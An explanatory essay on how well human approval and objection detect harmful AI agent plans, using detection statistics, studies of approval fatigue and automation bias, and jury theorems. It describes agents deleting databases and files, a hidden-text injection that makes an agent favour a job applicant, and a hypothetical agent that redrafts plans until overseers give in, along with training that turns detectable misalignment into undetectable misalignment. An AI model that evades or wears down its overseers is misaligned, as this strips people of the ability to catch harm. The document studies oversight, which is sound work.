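# Human approval and disapproval as a signal for detecting harmful AI plans

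## What human disapproval is meant to detect

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor what an AI system does or proposes to do, and intervene when they see a risk. In one form of oversight, the AI describes its plan before acting, and people read the description and give a verdict that helps decide whether the AI goes ahead. Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, already offer this. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a mode in which the agent explores the user's code and drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything.

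Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to cut its storage costs, and the agent proposes deleting every patient scan more than five years old. Ten staff members read the plan and eight object, most of them strongly. A sensible manager would pause the plan for at least a day or two, but can't be sure from the objections alone that it is harmful. If doctors still need the old scans, the eight have caught a serious harm. But if there is a complete second copy in an archive that the agent checked and didn't mention, they have blocked a harmless saving.

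The claim under examination is that strong disapproval from many people reliably shows a plan to be harmful. The converse is that harmful plans reliably draw disapproval, so a plan nobody objects to is safe. Either claim can be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both express trust in the judges (the people who read the plan and approve it or object). Judges who object only to plans that would kill patients outright will be right whenever they object, but they will let most other harms through. The converse holds without the original claim if judges object to every plan, since they never miss a harmful one but their objections don't help the manager distinguish harmful plans from safe ones.

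Both statements need a meaning for "harmful" that does not depend on people's verdict. If a harmful plan is one that people object to, the claim is true by definition and useless. Similarly, *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) notes that researchers have to choose a standard of fairness to study how well people detect unfair AI outputs. For the scans, the standard might be whether any patient gets worse care because of the deletion. With many plans, people disagree about the standard, so an objection may reflect a conflict of values instead of a detected harm.

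Much of the interest in approval as a guide for AI goes back to a proposal in *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), a series of essays on making AI safe. It proposes that an AI should choose whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. In *Approval directed agents*, the version of the essay on the reference website Arbital, this hypothetical overseer may think for a very long time and use powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. The ten hospital staff have none of these, so their verdict is at best an estimate of what they would conclude on reflection. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason for an AI to take such a verdict into account, which is that a person's decision to switch a robot off is evidence about what that person wants. A power cut caused by lightning would not be.

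### Plans, actions and outcomes

A person can judge the agent's plan, its individual actions, or the outcome. Someone who reads the plan to delete old scans has to predict its consequences from a description. Someone who sees a single action, such as a command that deletes one folder, knows exactly what the agent is about to do but may not know how the step fits into the plan. Someone who sees the outcome doesn't have to predict anything, but by then a patient's earlier scan may be gone.

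People seem to treat plans and single actions differently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take an individual action. Nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were harmful, and a user may well reject a safe plan because it is clumsy or solves the wrong problem, so these figures do not show that people are better at spotting danger in plans than in single actions.

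People's motives are also mixed when researchers ask them to judge plans directly. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people compared pairs of plans for an agent that had to deal with harm it had already caused. They rated each plan for comprehensiveness, focus and likelihood of success, among other qualities, and then chose the plan they would want the agent to carry out. They were told that no single answer was correct. This is a reasonable way to learn what people value in a plan, but it is difficult to use for detecting harm, because a bare "no" could reflect any of these qualities. Researchers have to ask about harm specifically, or at least ask for reasons.

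Human approval or disapproval of a plan applies only to the plan as described. If the agent departs from that description while carrying out the plan, the earlier approval is weak evidence about whether its actions are harmful.

### Two senses of "strong"

"Strong disapproval" can mean that each objector feels strongly, or that a large share of the judges object. If all ten judges on a panel are faintly uneasy, their disapproval is unanimous but mild. A panel where two of the ten are appalled has few objectors, but one of them may be the radiologist who uses the old scans every week.

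The strength of disapproval is useful when it tracks the size of the harm. In an example from Christiano's essay on approval, an AI is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that its overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives the right choice a 1 and every other choice a 0, the AI maximizes its expected rating by driving across, because that choice has a 99% chance of being right. The remedy in Arbital's version is to give a disastrous crossing a very bad rating and excessive caution only a small penalty. A yes-or-no vote on the hospital's plan has the same defect, because "this would be a nuisance" and "this would kill people" each count as one objection.

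But intensity can also reflect a judge's temperament or how alarming the plan's wording is, and one person's "strongly object" may be another's "object". This is one reason to count objections instead. Pooled disapproval is the combined verdict of several judges under a stated rule, such as "at least three of ten object". It is easy to define and check, but it discards intensity unless the rule includes it.

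### Hits, false alarms and base rates

How strongly an objection indicates harm depends on the hit rate, which is the share of harmful plans that judges object to, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless plans they object to. Both terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Langer and colleagues apply the theory to people who oversee AI, and distinguish two factors that affect these rates. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, and response bias is how readily the person reports an error, given the same evidence. If a hospital starts to punish staff for missing harmful plans, they will probably object more often to both harmful and harmless plans, without getting better at telling them apart.

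A third number is the base rate, the share of all plans that are harmful before anyone has judged them. Bayes' rule combines the three. It is simplest in terms of odds, the number of harmful plans for each harmless one:

odds of harm after an objection = odds of harm before it × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In an invented case, 20 of 1,000 plans are harmful, and a panel has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The odds of harm start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is 8, so an objection raises the odds to 8 to 49, a probability of about 14%. A direct count gives the same answer. The panel objects to 16 harmful plans and 98 harmless ones, so about six in seven of its objections are wrong, even though it is a fairly good panel.

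Silence has a separate likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful plans that pass without objection divided by the share of harmless plans that do. Here it is 20% ÷ 90%, or 0.22, which lowers the probability of harm from 2% to about 0.5%.

The table compares this panel with a reluctant one and a suspicious one, again with 20 harmful plans in 1,000. The suspicious panel's rates come from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models replaced human reviewers and accepted or rejected AI recommendations. To explain its error measures, the study describes a reviewer who rejects 99% of the wrong recommendations and 58% of the correct ones. The other two panels' rates are invented.

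| Panel | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of an objection | Chance of harm after an objection | Chance of harm after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 17% | 0.1% | 170 | 78% | 1.7% |
| Middling | 80% | 10% | 8 | 14% | 0.5% |
| Suspicious | 99% | 58% | 1.7 | 3% | 0.05% |

All three panels are equally good at telling harmful plans from harmless ones. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), is about 2.1 in every row. Here z converts a proportion to the matching point on a standard bell curve. The panels differ only in how readily they object. This difference alone makes the claim roughly true of the reluctant panel, because its silence is almost no evidence that a plan is harmless. The claim is quite false of the suspicious panel, whose silence is strong evidence of harmlessness. An organisation therefore partly chooses whether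 objections or silences deserve more trust when it tells its judges how cautious to be.

The base rate matters just as much. If 20% of plans were harmful, a plan that the middling panel objected to would have a 67% chance of being harmful. If one plan in a thousand were harmful, that chance would be less than 1%. Hit and false alarm rates measured on a test set full of harmful plans can therefore make harm seem much more likely after an objection than it will be in ordinary use, even if the judges behave identically in both settings.

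Stopping a plan on a 14% chance of harm is still reasonable if letting a harmful plan through is more than about six times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Objections can therefore be a good reason to pause even when they are not good evidence that the plan is harmful, and the claim is only about their value as evidence.

A reviewer who dislikes the plan to delete scans only because the agent's prose is irritating still scores a hit if the plan happens to be harmful. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore separately records "right-reason hits", in which the reviewer also names the criterion that the recommendation violated. These are the hits that help a manager who wants to repair the plan instead of dropping it.

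### Alarm or training target

Human verdicts can serve as an alarm, so that if people object to a plan, it does not go ahead. Developers can also use these verdicts as a training target, changing the AI so that people object less to what it produces.

The best-known way of training AI on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people to compare answers, and use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. RLHF is now one of several kinds of training that a language model goes through after learning to predict text. Lambert credits it with helping to make models helpful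 and harmless, but warns that the score is at best a proxy for what developers want, so a model can overfit to it.

An early experiment shows how little each judge contributes. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had contractors watch pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an AI playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. The contractors usually took three to five seconds to pick the better clip, and they gave feedback on less than 1% of what the AI did. The reward model then assigned each clip a score r so as to fit the rule

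probability that a person prefers A to B = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Under this rule, a gap of 1 between two scores means that people pick the higher-scoring clip about 73% of the time. The data record which clip people picked but not how strongly they preferred it, so a clip they find slightly worse gets the same score as one that horrifies them if both lose equally often. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes when the choice is clear.

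The likelihood ratio of an objection can change once developers train on it. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, illustrates this with a test for misaligned models, meaning models whose aims differ from what their developers intended. In the example, one training method in ten produces an aligned model, 90% of aligned models pass the test, and 90% of misaligned models fail it. A developer who tests each finished model, discards the failures and tries another method will end up with an aligned model half the time, because odds of 10 to 90 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 9 give even odds. If the developer instead penalises the model during training whenever it fails, and the test is easy to get round, MacDermott expects the chance of alignment to stay at about 10%, because training will mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable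 misalignment. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the arithmetic, this figure is a judgement about how training behaves.

MacDermott gives the analogy of searching for a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find one, but a poster offering a million pounds for the translation will attract a passer-by with a translation app.

Human verdicts may still have a place in training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals with some connection to alignment, and argues that some of these work better in training and others work better when kept out of it. But if a panel's hit rate was measured before the agent trained on the panel's verdicts, nobody can assume it still holds afterward. Approval may also become less reliable without any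 training. If the hospital's agent answers each objection by redrafting the same plan until the staff give in, the final approval is weaker evidence than approval of a fresh plan, since the agent may have changed only the wording.

### From the plan to the AI's response

According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, overseers can detect a problem only if the relevant information is available to them and they notice it and interpret it correctly. To act on the problem, they also need the authority and skill to intervene and a feasible way to do so.

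When several people judge a plan, this becomes a chain from the plan to what the judges see, each person's verdict, the pooled verdict and finally the AI's response. At the hospital, the agent's description has to reveal that the scans have no second copy. Each member of staff has to see why that matters and be willing to object. The rule for combining their verdicts has to let the radiologist's objection count even if the other nine see no problem. The agent then has to stop when the panel tells it to, without looking for another way to delete the scans. The agent affects both the first and last steps, since it writes the description and carries out or ignores the verdict.

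Failures at each step compound. Suppose descriptions reveal the harm in 90% of harmful plans, the panel objects to 80% of those and to none of the rest, and the AI heeds 90% of objections. This process then stops only about 65% of harmful plans.

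## How often people object to dangerous actions

Real judges may do much worse than a panel with an 80% hit rate. In August 2026, Anthropic published what is probably the largest test of whether people object when an AI agent proposes something dangerous. The test covered permission prompts, in which a coding agent shows the user a proposed command and waits for them to approve or reject it.

### One dangerous command among many

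Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with its agent, Claude Code, in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic then gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate AI model that reads each command and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

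The testers objected to 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Both stopped 137 commands. The classifier also blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers objected to 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester objected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

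The testers objected to 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so adding a person to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have objected to about 16. The lower number suggests that the commands that got past the classifier also looked unusually harmless to people.

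Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Tiredness may not explain all of this decline. Testers who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so careless testers may have seen a larger share of the late commands.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those where the classifier approved them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and flagged sessions are not typical, but it suggests that people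 miss dangerous actions in their own work too.

Anthropic published these results while making the classifier the default in its product, so it had a commercial reason to compare the classifier with hurried reviewers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cautions that the classifier is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The 13.6% rate comes from people responding to prompts that interrupted other work, and it might be far higher if reading commands were their whole job.

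### What one person's objection is worth

Anthropic did not publish how often the same testers rejected harmless commands, which we need to know to turn the hit rate into a likelihood ratio. The nearest substitute is the rejection rate among Claude Code's ordinary users, who reject 3% of permission requests. Nearly all requests are presumably harmless, so 3% should be close to these users' false alarm rate.

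likelihood ratio of an objection = 13.6% ÷ 3% ≈ 4.5

Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a single person clicking through prompts approves 86.4% of dangerous commands and 97% of harmless ones. Approval lowers the probability that a command is dangerous only slightly, from 0.1% to 0.089%. An objection raises it to about 0.45%, so a command that the person rejects is still more than 99% likely to be harmless.

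Obeying the objection still makes sense if letting a dangerous command through is more than about 220 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Losing a live database could easily be that much worse than retyping a command.

These testers had a hit rate of 13.6% and a false alarm rate of 3%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8. The cautious panels described earlier all had a d′ of about 2.1, so the testers were worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, as well as reluctant to object. Telling such people to object more readily would catch more dangerous commands, but with many more false alarms than the panels would raise at the same hit rate.

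The likelihood ratio is calculated from rates for two different groups of people, and it is quite sensitive to the false alarm rate, the share of harmless commands that people reject. The ratio would be nearly 14 if the testers rejected only 1% of harmless commands, but 1.4 if they rejected 10%. Anthropic earlier reported a 93% acceptance rate for ordinary users, which would put the false alarm rate near 7% and the ratio near 2.

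The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. In *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), an experiment that recorded programmers' brain activity, participants who used an agent on an unfamiliar old codebase reported higher trust in AI than the other participants did. This gives some reason to think that people guarding their own files might object more often. But mental load in that experiment was highest when people used the agent on their own projects, which could make them miss more dangerous actions. Anthropic's testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Both facts probably raised the hit rate.

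### Why a high rejection rate proves little

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, but they could do so with almost any level of skill at detecting harm. If they rejected plans at random, they would object to harmful and harmless plans at the same rate, so the likelihood ratio of their objections would be 1.

The rejection rate limits how informative an objection can be. If harmful plans are rare, almost all rejected plans are harmless, so the false alarm rate must be close to the 39% rejection rate. Even if users rejected every harmful plan, the likelihood ratio of an objection could not be much above 100% ÷ 39%, or 2.6. The corresponding limit for permission requests is about 33. Frequent objection therefore makes each objection less informative, and any benefit has to come from making approvals more trustworthy. Whether it does depends on the share of harmful plans that users reject,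 which Anthropic did not test.

Timing may partly explain the gap between plans and permission requests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers who begin overseeing coding agents as early as configuration and planning. Sending a plan back at that stage takes little effort.

People can also prevent harm without noticing it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised an agent that operated websites containing manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Supervision helped, mainly because participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Yet 66% said they had noticed no manipulative design, compared with 59% when they worked alone. A manager who read these objections as reports of manipulation would usually have been wrong about what the participants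 had noticed.

A low rejection rate can also make human supervision look weaker than it is. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who ignores the prompts but stops the agent when it does something odd may be supervising it reasonably well, and the 3% figure does not capture this.

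### Other measurements

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) allows a better estimate of the likelihood ratio because it reports both rates for the same people. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had set and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their false alarm rate was therefore 5.9%, and the likelihood ratio of an objection was about 10.

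That is more than double the estimate for Anthropic's testers, for several possible reasons. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, the session was short, and 39% of the actions were excessive, which constantly reminded participants that the assistant could overstep. At that base rate, an action that a participant objected to had an 87% chance of being excessive. If only one in 1,000 actions were excessive, the chance would be 1% with the same participants.

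Yan's standard was also whether the user had authorised the action, not whether it would do harm. Only 4 of the 34 participants blocked an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and it is hard to call the other 30 careless. But 12 of them approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked for either.

People do much worse when the agent itself is misleading them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had supposedly compromised. In one task, hidden text in a job application made the agent favour that applicant. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% could describe what had gone wrong. A warning beside every response raised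 the 8.6% to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. Noticing something odd when asked later is easier than objecting at the time, so the share who would have stopped the agent may be even smaller.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested 36 people who could program in Python. A coding agent sometimes gave them code with a defect that passed the automatic checks, which they had been told covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so any overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers plant.

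Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed the defect. In 79% of the tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better indicator. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. An organisation deciding how far to trust an approval might learn more from review time than from the reviewer's confidence.

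| Study | Judges | What they had to catch | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | A clearly dangerous command | 13.6% | 3% (other users) | 4.5 |
| Yan | 34 people without a software background | An action beyond the task | 59.6% | 5.9% | 10 |
| Li and colleagues | 303 users of AI | Deception by a compromised agent | 8.6% to 25%, depending on the warning | Unknown | Unknown |
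| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | A hidden defect in code | 39% | Unknown | Unknown |

The hit rates differ too much for an average to be useful. But in all four experiments people failed to stop a large share of what they should have, so one person's approval is weak evidence of safety across quite different kinds of task.

### Why people approve what they should stop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They describe several mechanisms, some with considerably better evidence than others.

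**Approval fatigue** means that people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. It resembles what psychologists call the vigilance decrement, which *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) defines as an increase in the probability of critical errors as someone spends longer on a task. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits this pattern. Anthropic also reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

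*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and judged that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any command it contains.

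Some of this inattention is a reasonable choice. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a careful reading takes 20 seconds, a user has to read for more than five hours, on average, to find one dangerous command. Interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adjusted their scrutiny to the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Several often skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it.

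Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to restore their attention. Another group in Yan's experiment first wrote standing rules for the assistant, and mostly chose to have it ask them each time. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. The groups are not strictly comparable, because people's own rules determined which prompts they saw. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that people approve too much only because they are tired of being asked.

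**Habituation** is a slower change in which a long run of uneventful approvals makes the next one more automatic. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

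Approval may also have risen because the agents' code got better, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They think the drop in comments favours habituation, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Stronger evidence for habituation is that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date. If better agents were the cause, newcomers should have become more approving too. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a steady rise in approval, but not the decline in the language of reviews that its authors had expected.

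A visible failure seems to make people more watchful only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, but in 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came in between. This evidence is tentative, because those 11 cases came from only six people and having seen an obvious failure at any earlier point made no overall difference. If the pattern holds up, human oversight would be less effective for reliable agents, whose rare failures come after long runs of good work.

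**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. It can affect people who aren't tired or bored. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Rejecting a permission prompt often takes extra effort too, because the user has to work out what the agent should do instead, while approving takes one click.

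In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public first gave their own answer and then saw an AI's recommendation. The researchers counted automation bias only when someone switched to a wrong answer because the AI had recommended it. This happened in 3.9% of cases in one sample and 9.0% in the other. The rates may be low partly because people had already committed to an answer, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend committing first as a safeguard. By contrast, someone who reads a permission prompt usually has no opinion of the command before learning that the agent wants to run it.

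Warnings can also strengthen the bias. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the stronger warnings and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward. Some took the warnings as a sign of careful design.

The evidence for **loss of skill** is the weakest. Skill does seem to help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In Li and colleagues' study, technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other users (6.8% versus 9.6%), but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

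Neither comparison shows that using agents makes people less skilled. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of professional deskilling, and early evidence that people have weaker connectivity between brain regions while writing essays with a language model. This evidence does not show that a programmer who supervises agents for a year gets worse at spotting a dangerous command. To show that, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly, with and without the agent.

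Organisations can at least measure how well their own judges perform. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. Anthropic's experiment in effect planted one canary per tester. A single organisation would need many canaries, because even with 100, a hit rate of 14% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. To measure the false alarm rate, it would also have to count how often the same people objected to ordinary commands over the same period.

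## Combining the objections of many people

One person's approval or objection is weak evidence about a plan's safety. Whether asking more people helps depends mainly on how many objections it takes to stop the plan and whether the people asked tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for asking more people is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two conditions. Every member must have the same chance of being right, and that chance must be above one half. The members' errors must also be independent, meaning that one member's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. If both conditions hold, the majority becomes more likely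 to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

When members err independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101. If each member is right only 40% of the time, these figures fall to 25% and 2%, so extra members make the group less accurate. If errors are not independent, extra members may add nothing. For example, a group of 101 in which everyone copies the same person is right only as often as that person.

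Anthropic's testers would break the first condition on harmful plans. Suppose that 2% of plans are harmful, and that each judge objects to 13.6% of the harmful plans and 3% of the harmless ones, the rates estimated earlier for people approving a coding agent's commands. Each judge is then right about only 13.6% of the harmful plans, so a larger group is more likely to approve them by majority. This is easy to miss because each judge is still right about 95% of all plans, since most plans are harmless and the judge approves most plans. Applying Condorcet's theorem to that 95% would wrongly predict an almost perfect majority. A very large group would be right 98% of the time but miss every harmful plan.

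Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, show how to avoid this. Animals watching for predators, one of their examples, can flee from nothing or fail to flee from a real threat. A large group makes few errors of either kind if it sounds the alarm whenever the share of members who object passes a threshold between its members' false alarm rate and their hit rate. With the judges above, close to 13.6% of a large group will object to a harmful plan and close to 3% to a harmless one, so a threshold of 8% separates the two. A majority rule works in large groups only if judges object to more than half of harmful plans and fewer than half of harmless ones.

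In a panel of 100 independent judges with these rates, the rule "stop if at least eight object" catches 97% of harmful plans and blocks 1.1% of harmless ones. So people who are each poor at noticing danger could make an excellent panel, if their errors really were independent.

### Ten judges, four rules

Most panels would be much smaller than that. With ten independent judges, the chance that nobody objects to a harmful plan is 0.864^10, or 23%, so at least one judge objects to 77% of harmful plans. Each judge has a 0.97 chance of not objecting to a harmless plan, so the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of 26%. The table shows the results under stricter rules, again assuming that 2% of plans are harmful.

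| Rule for stopping the plan | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm if stopped | Chance of harm if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single judge objects (no panel) | 13.6% | 3% | 4.5 | 8% | 1.8% |
| Any one of ten objects | 77% | 26% | 2.9 | 6% | 0.6% |
| At least two of ten object | 40% | 3.5% | 12 | 19% | 1.2% |
| At least three of ten object | 14% | 0.3% | 52 | 52% | 1.7% |
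| A majority (at least six) objects | 0.08% | 0.00001% | 5,900 | 99% | 2.0% |

Requiring two objections catches about three times as many harmful plans as a single judge would, with only slightly more false alarms. Requiring three catches no more than a single judge would, but cuts false alarms to a tenth.

If six of these ten judges object, the plan is almost certainly harmful, but six of them will object to fewer than one harmful plan in 1,000. Strong pooled disapproval can therefore be very good evidence of harm even though nearly all harmful plans don't receive it. An organisation that waited for a majority to object would almost never stop a harmless plan, and might take this as a sign that its panel was working well.

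If the base rate were one in 1,000 instead of one in 50, the chance of harm would be only 5% after three objections and about 85% after six.

### When judges make the same mistakes

These figures assume that, once we know whether a plan is harmful, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. Secret voting stops judges from copying each other, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, votes are also correlated when they have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts, or even heat and noise in the room. The ten hospital staff who judge the plan to delete old scans, for example, all read the same description, which the agent wrote.

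A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the damage. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.6 independent judges (10 ÷ 2.8). A hundred would be worth 4.8, and no number would be worth more than 5 (1 ÷ 0.2). So after the first ten or so, recruiting more people of the same kind adds little.

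*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives an estimate for people, using data in which 100 people had judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. Kohli drew labels at random from those the 100 people gave, so the estimate reflects the correlation that arises because some sentences confuse almost everyone. It leaves out any extra correlation among people who work together or had the same training, so a real panel's judgments could easily be more correlated.

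Correlation does more harm to some rules than to others. Suppose the same ten judges object at the same average rates, but some plans look alarming to nearly everyone and others to nearly no one, so that the correlation between any two judges' verdicts is 0.2 for harmful plans and also for harmless ones. (The calculation uses a standard model, the beta-binomial, for how the objection rate varies between plans.)

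| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten objects | 54% | 15% | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| At least two | 33% | 7.1% | 4.7 | 12 |
| At least three | 21% | 3.8% | 5.5 | 52 |
| At least six | 4.3% | 0.5% | 8.0 | 5,900 |

When six of the ten judges object, the chance that the plan is harmful is now 14%, down from 99%. This is a serious problem for the claim that strong disapproval from many people reliably shows harm, because we would expect large majorities to provide the strongest evidence. Six independent judges would very rarely all object wrongly to the same plan, but if the judges share a way of being wrong, a single plan that triggers it can lead six of them to object wrongly.

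The effective number of judges does not predict how often a majority will be right, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers. The study found that the measured correlation between judges rises when most of them fail on the same items, but can fall when only a subgroup shares a weakness, even while majority decisions get worse. For the second case, the researchers tested a method that ranks decisions by their support outside the subgroup. The hospital could similarly ask whether anyone outside the IT department objects.

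Adding AI judges to a panel may add less independence than their number suggests, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine models, from seven model families, were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Hossain and colleagues tested three newer models from different companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Adding weaker models to a group of strong ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups failed on different items. Neither study measured how much models' errors overlap with people's, and the benefit of a mixed panel would depend on that overlap.

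Pooling can work well in practice. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, groups of radiologists found more true cases and raised fewer false alarms than individuals did, and they outperformed their best member. The gains levelled off at about nine people. But radiologists have trained for the task and already do it fairly well. By contrast, Kohli found that the best single model beat the panel on two of the three sentence datasets and matched it on the third. The jury theorem assumes equally good judges, and when some are much better than the rest, the others can outvote them.

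### Approving and objecting together

In the worst case, the whole profession is wrong. From 1956 to 1985, the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended in his popular childcare book that babies sleep on their fronts. According to a historical passage in *Gender-Affirming Treatment of Gender Dysphoria in Youth*, this advice became widespread and rested mostly on clinical judgement. Doctors thought that babies on their backs might choke on vomit, and some early research seemed to support this.

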